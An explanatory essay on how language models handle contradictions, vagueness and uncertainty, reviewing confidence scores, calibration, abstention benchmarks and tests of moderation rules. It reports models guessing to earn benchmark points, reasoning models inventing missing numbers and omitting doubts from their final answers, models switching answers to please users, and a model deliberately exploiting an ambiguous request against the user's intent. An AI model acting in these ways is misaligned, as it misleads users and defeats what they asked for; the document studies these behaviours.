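The training could plausibly teach models to report too many contradictions. It penalises denying a contradiction much more heavily than leaving a proof incomplete, and the training data contain no consistent statements, so reporting a contradiction is never a mistake. Chen and colleagues reward proof steps that Z3 verifies, which ought to help, because no valid proof can derive a contradiction from consistent statements. But Z3 only checks that a step is valid in classical logic, so by the rule of explosion, any step from contradictory premises passes. The program would have to test the premises separately to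 prevent this.

In one worked example, a model was asked whether an omnipotent being could create a task it can't complete and remain omnipotent. The model answered that there was no contradiction, since a being that can't create such a task can still complete every task. This verdict got no credit. The model then explained that omnipotence doesn't include doing the logically impossible, which got full credit even though it supports the verdict.

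Another example is the heap. The model human answer says that if removing a grain can sometimes turn a heap into something else, there must be a sharp cutoff, and that this is "also a contradiction" because nobody can identify the cutoff. But a cutoff that nobody can identify isn't a contradiction, and epistemicists believe that such a cutoff exists. A language model trained on such answers would learn to treat vagueness as a kind of paradox.

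It is still unclear whether the trained models raise more false alarms, but testing them on Bae's solvable circles could show this. The models' better results on school mathematics, where the small Qwen model rose from 85% to 90%, are little evidence either way, because such problems seldom involve circles of truth claims.

### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small, old or both, and nobody seems to have published similar tests of the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence is in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026), which included OpenAI's gpt-5.6 models. Each model had to decide whether one ordinary sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On pairs where at least 80% of human annotators agreed, gpt-5.6-sol matched their answer 92% of the time. So it can usually tell a contradiction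 from a lack of information in everyday language, at least in cases that people find clear.

Chan and colleagues mainly asked models to explain how two seemingly contradictory statements could both be true. For example, "Cassie hates coffee" and "She buys coffee every day" are compatible if Cassie buys it for her colleagues. The best model, again gpt-5.6-sol, succeeded on 63% of 195 pairs, as judged by another language model. This skill would help with conflicting records, but not with the liar sentence.

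The strongest current models may well solve Bae's circles easily. The three-speaker circle has only eight assignments to check, and models that reason at length did far better than the others on Lin and colleagues' maps. But Bae instructed the models to consider every assignment. Someone who asks in passing whether two contract clauses that refer to each other make sense gives no such instruction, and a model that judges the clauses by how they sound could still report a paradox that isn't there.

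## What a language model's expressed uncertainty can tell a user

A user who asks a language model whether two contract clauses make sense together may see a confidence score beside the answer. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, a percentage it writes out, or how much its answers vary when someone repeats the question.

### What the scores respond to

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. If it gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3 at the start of a reply, a program can report 0.7 as the model's confidence in "yes". Longer answers are harder to score this way, because wording affects the probabilities. A model that always gives the year 1961 may divide its probability between "1961" and "In 1961", so the probability of either wording understates the model's confidence in the year.

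The first stage of training, *pretraining*, tends to make these probabilities well calibrated. The model learns to predict text, and training penalizes it for giving a low probability to what comes next. If its 90% predictions came true only 70% of the time, lowering those probabilities would reduce the penalty, so training should lower them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise version of this argument. It also reproduces OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 answering multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards some answers over others. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), later training often concentrates probability on fewer tokens, and the people who rate answers for that training often prefer confident ones.

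A model generates a stated confidence percentage as text, so the number may not match its token probabilities. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can judge their own answers reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which stated confidence performed poorly or didn't carry over to new kinds of question.

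Repeating a question can reveal uncertainty that a single answer doesn't show. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

*Semantic entropy*, which became well known in 2024, measures this kind of disagreement. A program collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, so that "1961" and "In 1961" count as one answer, and calculates how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all the groups. Suppose ten replies about the barber's year of birth include six that mean 1961, three that mean 1964 and one that means 1959. The entropy is about 1.3 bits. An even split between two answers gives 1 bit, and complete agreement gives 0, even if all ten replies give the same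 wrong year.

### One score, three next steps

Suppose a user gives a model a photograph of Tom and asks it three questions, ten times each, in separate conversations. For the question about baldness, she also gives the model his exact hair count. The model answers "yes" five times and "no" five times to each question, so the semantic entropy is 1 bit for each. Suppose also that its token probabilities and stated confidence are 50%.

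| Question | Useful next step | What should happen to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does Tom have fewer than 7,000 hairs? | Count the hairs | All ten should match the count |
| Is Tom, with 8,214 hairs, bald? | Call him a borderline case, or ask what the user needs the word for | They should follow whatever boundary the user sets |
| Is "this sentence is false" true? | Explain that each answer leads to the other | "Yes" and "no" should both disappear |

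Asking a thousand times instead of ten would measure the split more accurately, but it wouldn't show what caused it.

More specialised scores have the same weakness. In experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues, described in ICLR Blogposts, estimators meant to detect ignorance predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as estimators meant to detect noise did. The noise estimators also detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the ignorance estimators, which were the ones intended for that task. So a score labelled "lack of knowledge" may instead reflect people's disagreement about a word.

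### Calibration when no answer is correct

Researchers can't test a model's calibration on borderline cases of "bald" by counting hairs. They have to choose a substitute for the correct answer, and that choice can reverse the test's result.

Suppose ten people label each of 100 photographs, and every photograph gets six votes for "bald" and four for "not bald". A model gives "bald" a probability of 0.6 every time.

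| What counts as correct | Is 0.6 calibrated? | Brier penalty for reporting 0.6 | Brier penalty for reporting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority vote | No, "bald" is correct all 100 times | 0.16 | 0 |
| The vote of one labeller, chosen at random | Yes, "bald" is correct about 60% of the time | 0.24 on average | 0.40 on average |

Scoring a model against the majority vote of human labellers rewards it for treating borderline men as clearly bald. Scoring it against individual labellers, or against the whole distribution of their votes, preserves their disagreement. But an output of 0.6 is then a prediction that six in ten labellers will call a man bald, not a 60% chance that he is bald, and the same model could look badly calibrated against a different group of labellers.

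Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025), in *VAQUUM*, compared models with people in this way. They asked 203 English speakers to rate statements such as "There are many horses in the image" on a sliding scale from completely inaccurate to completely accurate. They also tested several small models that process both images and text. The probabilities that LLaVA-OneVision assigned to sentences with "many" had a correlation of 0.52 with the human ratings, while those from Molmo had a correlation of −0.17.

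Wong and colleagues also got inconsistent results across their three methods of measurement, which were sentence probabilities, stated scores and multiple-choice questions. Even the resemblance between LLaVA's probabilities and the human ratings disappeared when the prompt asked for a description of the image instead of the amount of something in it. These models are old, but the inconsistency is a reason not to treat any one score as a model's "real" confidence that a vague word applies.

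### Why models guess when they lack a fact

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at someone's birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, therefore scores better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is why models still tend to guess after training. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

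Kalai and colleagues trace language models' factual errors to pretraining. No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model can't work out a birthday that it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a newly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They don't consider such errors inevitable in a finished product, since a program could answer from a database and otherwise say "I don't know".

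"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target, t, in a test's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and declining to answer earns 0. A wrong answer loses 1 point if the target is 0.5 and 9 points if it is 0.9. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer when the target is 0.5, because it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points on average. It should decline when the target is 0.9, because answering would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average.

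Researchers can check a language model's expressed uncertainty against its accuracy when the questions have an answer key. For "Is Tom bald?", where Tom is a borderline case, they would first have to decide whether "yes" is correct. They could mark "I don't know" as the right reply, but the test would then reward a model for describing vagueness as missing information.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, measures guessing with a set of 3,000 factual questions. A model can fail to answer a question correctly by guessing wrong or by declining to answer, and the firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of these failures that are wrong guesses. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

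| Model | Rate of guessing when it has no correct answer |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

How often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer greatly affects how far a user can trust its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 of every 100 questions right. Of the other 42, it answers about 5 wrongly and declines to answer about 37, so about 92% of the answers it gives are correct. If it guessed at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, it would give about 25 wrong answers, and only 70% of its answers would be correct.

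A model with a low rate may still decline questions when it shouldn't. Gemini 4 Argon answers ten fewer questions per hundred correctly than Carbon. Some of that gap may come from missing knowledge, and some from declining questions it could have answered.

Kalai and colleagues wanted the main tests to stop rewarding guesses, and Artificial Analysis' overall index partly meets that goal. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking* reports that accuracy counts for 10% of the index and a low rate of guessing for another 5%. If a model gets half the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and declines the rest, one more guess would raise its expected score under these weights only if the guess had a better than two-in-three chance of being right.

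### Questions that nobody should answer directly

AbstentionBench tests a wider range of troublesome questions. Kirichenko and colleagues gathered more than 35,000 from 20 datasets and sorted them into six types. The last column shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, avoided a direct answer when it should have.

| Type | Example | Nearest condition | Avoided a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
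| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Ignorance | 79% |
| Out-of-date knowledge | What is the audience score of a series' latest season? | Ignorance | 95% |
| Missing context | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kilogram, if nobody gives its weight? | Ignorance | 69% |
| Unclear intent | When did "we" last miss the tournament? | Ambiguity | 82% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | Partly vagueness | 73% |
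| False premise | Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds? | A premise that conflicts with the facts | 53% |

This model did worst on questions with false premises. Someone who asks how fast winged leopards are needs to hear that leopards have no wings, and an estimate of their speed leaves that mistake uncorrected.

However, the percentages don't show whether the model identified the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it admits ignorance, asks for clarification or corrects a premise. "I don't know" would therefore pass on the leopard question, even though it doesn't tell the user that leopards have no wings. The scoring also depends on another language model, whose judgments matched human labels 88% of the time. None of the six types is specific to liar sentences or to borderline cases in which all the facts are known.

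Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which their developers had made them:

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, its reasoning version | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, its reasoning version | 80% | 43% |

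The reasoning versions answered a few more questions correctly but abstained 24 percentage points less often on average. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, where reasoning training helps most. When a problem lacked a necessary number, the models often made one up. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards definite, checkable answers.

The reasoning that these models wrote before answering often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable even when the models fail to abstain. A user who reads only the final answer may therefore miss a doubt that the model wrote down. Reading the full reasoning can lead to false alarms, though. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as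 abstentions, they also flagged more questions that the model was right to answer. The model s1.1, for example, has learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own work, so it may express doubt even when it should answer.

Both kinds of model did better when a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) described when to abstain, and they didn't decline many more answerable questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% came from its high reasoning setting, so newer reasoning models can also avoid guessing. But Artificial Analysis tests how models handle missing knowledge, and a model that declines obscure factual questions might still invent a dog's weight.

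### Vague words that get a definite answer

A split between "yes" and "no" shows the user that something is unsettled, but models often pick a meaning for a vague word without visible hesitation. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, that "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had it choose the percentage. Tabach then replaced "slightly" with each of nine other words.

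"Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50%. "Moderately" produced a median of 45%, less than "slightly", and the stronger words produced 60% to 70%. With random sampling turned off, each of the four weak words gave 50% in all 30 runs. Turning sampling on spread out the answers but didn't separate the words. The model may just default to the midpoint, so even perfect agreement among the runs wouldn't show that "slightly" means 50%.

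The words mattered less when Tabach also told the model the current percentage. When it was 0% or 5%, the strong words led to results about 40 points higher than the weak ones, but when it was 75%, all ten words led to 80%.

When asked for a "considerable" increase from 89%, the model left the percentage unchanged in 121 of 300 runs, usually explaining that the shares of the architects' time had to add up to 100%. That reason doesn't fully explain the refusals, though a user might conclude from it that her instructions contradicted each other. The limit did leave only 11 points for an increase, but when the instruction said "drastically", the model usually raised the share almost as far as it could go. A user could discover this difference by trying another word.

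Tabach studied one model on one task and chose the order of the ten words without testing it on people. The experiment shows that this model treats words that seem to differ in meaning as equivalent, but it doesn't measure how far the model's usage differs from that of ordinary users.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) worry about the same habit in higher-stakes settings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model picks one, bypassing the people who would normally debate what the term means. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing every book. For a borderline book, a "yes" or "no" from the model hides the fact that someone had a decision to make.

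People also settle open terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a court or a medical body gives reasons under its own name, and others can appeal its decisions. A single model can apply its interpretation to millions of questions with no such procedure. They accept that models often have to choose one meaning to be useful. Their paper mostly classifies risks, so it doesn't establish how often choosing a meaning without saying so does harm.

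### A rule against "harmful" posts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use "harmful" as an example of a word that is both ambiguous and vague. It can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and each of these has borderline cases. Suppose a forum bans harmful posts and uses a language model to enforce the ban. Its rulebook adds that any post stating an overdose amount is harmful, and that moderators must never remove a safety warning. The model splits evenly between "remove" and "keep" on three posts:

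- One states that Dana works alone at the Elm Street pharmacy until midnight.
- One mocks a named amateur singer's voice at length, without threats or slurs.
- One warns that eight tablets of a certain painkiller put the writer's brother in hospital.

The forum's operator can use the questions about evidence, stipulation and consistency to tell ignorance, vagueness and paradox apart, changing one thing at a time and running each version in fresh conversations.

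For Dana's post, the operator supplies the missing fact of who wrote it. The answers should move to "keep" if Dana wrote it to tell customers when she is working, and to "remove" if a man she had blocked wrote it.

More facts about the singer shouldn't help much, because the post itself shows what the writer did. The operator can instead define "harmful" to cover all mockery of private individuals, which should produce "remove", or only threats and slurs, which should produce "keep".

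Leaving the painkiller post up breaks one rule, and removing it breaks another. Redefining "harmful" in general terms won't resolve the conflict while both specific rules remain. Deleting either rule from a test copy of the rulebook should make the answers agree, and which answer they agree on should depend on which rule was deleted. The operator then has to decide which rule takes priority.

| Cause of the split | Supply the relevant fact | Stipulate a boundary for "harmful" | Delete one of two conflicting rules |
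|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Answers follow the fact | Little change, unless the boundary makes the fact irrelevant | No such pair of rules |
| Vague word | Little change | Answers follow the boundary | No such pair of rules |
| Conflicting rules | Little change | Little change | Answers follow the remaining rule |

A rulebook could contain something like the liar sentence. Suppose this forum keeps a post exactly when a partner site doesn't remove it, and the partner site removes a post exactly when this forum keeps it. Then this forum keeps each post exactly when it doesn't keep it. No fact about the post or definition of "harmful" would resolve the contradiction, so someone has to change one of the cross-references. The operator should first confirm the contradiction with a solver, since some models report contradictions in circular statements that have a consistent answer.

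### Testing the rule on people

Asking a language model directly whether a rule is vague seems to work badly. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) tested rules that sound decisive but divide people in practice, and rules that sound vague but that people agree on in practice. A language model's direct ratings failed to tell the two kinds apart. Dong and colleagues had more success asking many raters, real or simulated, whether a rule permits each of a set of cases.

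The disagreement score is 4x(1 − x), where x is the average probability that a rater would permit a case. It runs from 0, when everyone gives the same firm verdict, to 1, when x is one half. Suppose ten moderators judge the post about the singer. The score is 1 if every moderator is completely undecided, but also if five firmly say "keep" and five firmly say "remove". Dong and colleagues therefore divide the score into a part that comes from indecision within each person, which is the whole score in the first case, and a part that comes from differences between people, which is the whole score in the second.

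In work by Chen and Zhang, extra context reduced individual indecision, and discussion reduced disagreement between people. Using the same remedy for every case tended to improve one problem and worsen the other. The distinction between indecision and disagreement doesn't correspond neatly to the one between ignorance and vagueness. Moderators who know every fact may be undecided because "harmful" is vague, and they may firmly disagree because they have different values or have made different guesses about who wrote Dana's post.

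### Where the checks fail

Many posts combine these problems. Adding the fact that a former colleague wrote the post about Dana as a joke may raise the "remove" votes from five to seven without settling the answer, because it is still unclear whether a careless joke counts as harmful. Changing only the definition might not settle it either. The operator would have to try combinations of facts and definitions, which takes many more runs.

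The boundary check can also give a false positive. A rule to remove any post about a person's workplace would make all ten answers about Dana's post agree, because the author's identity would no longer matter. But the original question was still one of missing information. Agreement after stipulating a rule shows that the rule is clear, but doesn't show that vagueness caused the split.

Another problem is that some models change their answers to please the user. *The System Hallucination Scale* notes that human raters prefer replies that agree with them, and developers train models on such ratings. If the operator writes "Actually, I think this post is fine" and the model switches to "keep", it may only be following the hint. As a control, the operator can add a sentence that should make no difference, such as the time of day when the post appeared. If that changes the answers as much as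 the author's identity does, the check has measured the model's suggestibility.

A model may also recognise that an instruction is unclear and interpret it to suit its own goal. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible while complying with a user's requests. When the user asked for "some" of the objects, Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials. Asked separately what the user wanted, it correctly answered "more than one" every time. A moderation model told to keep members active could explain the word "harmful" sensibly and still read it narrowly when judging a popular post. The operator could detect this only by comparing the model's verdicts on similar posts from popular and unpopular members.
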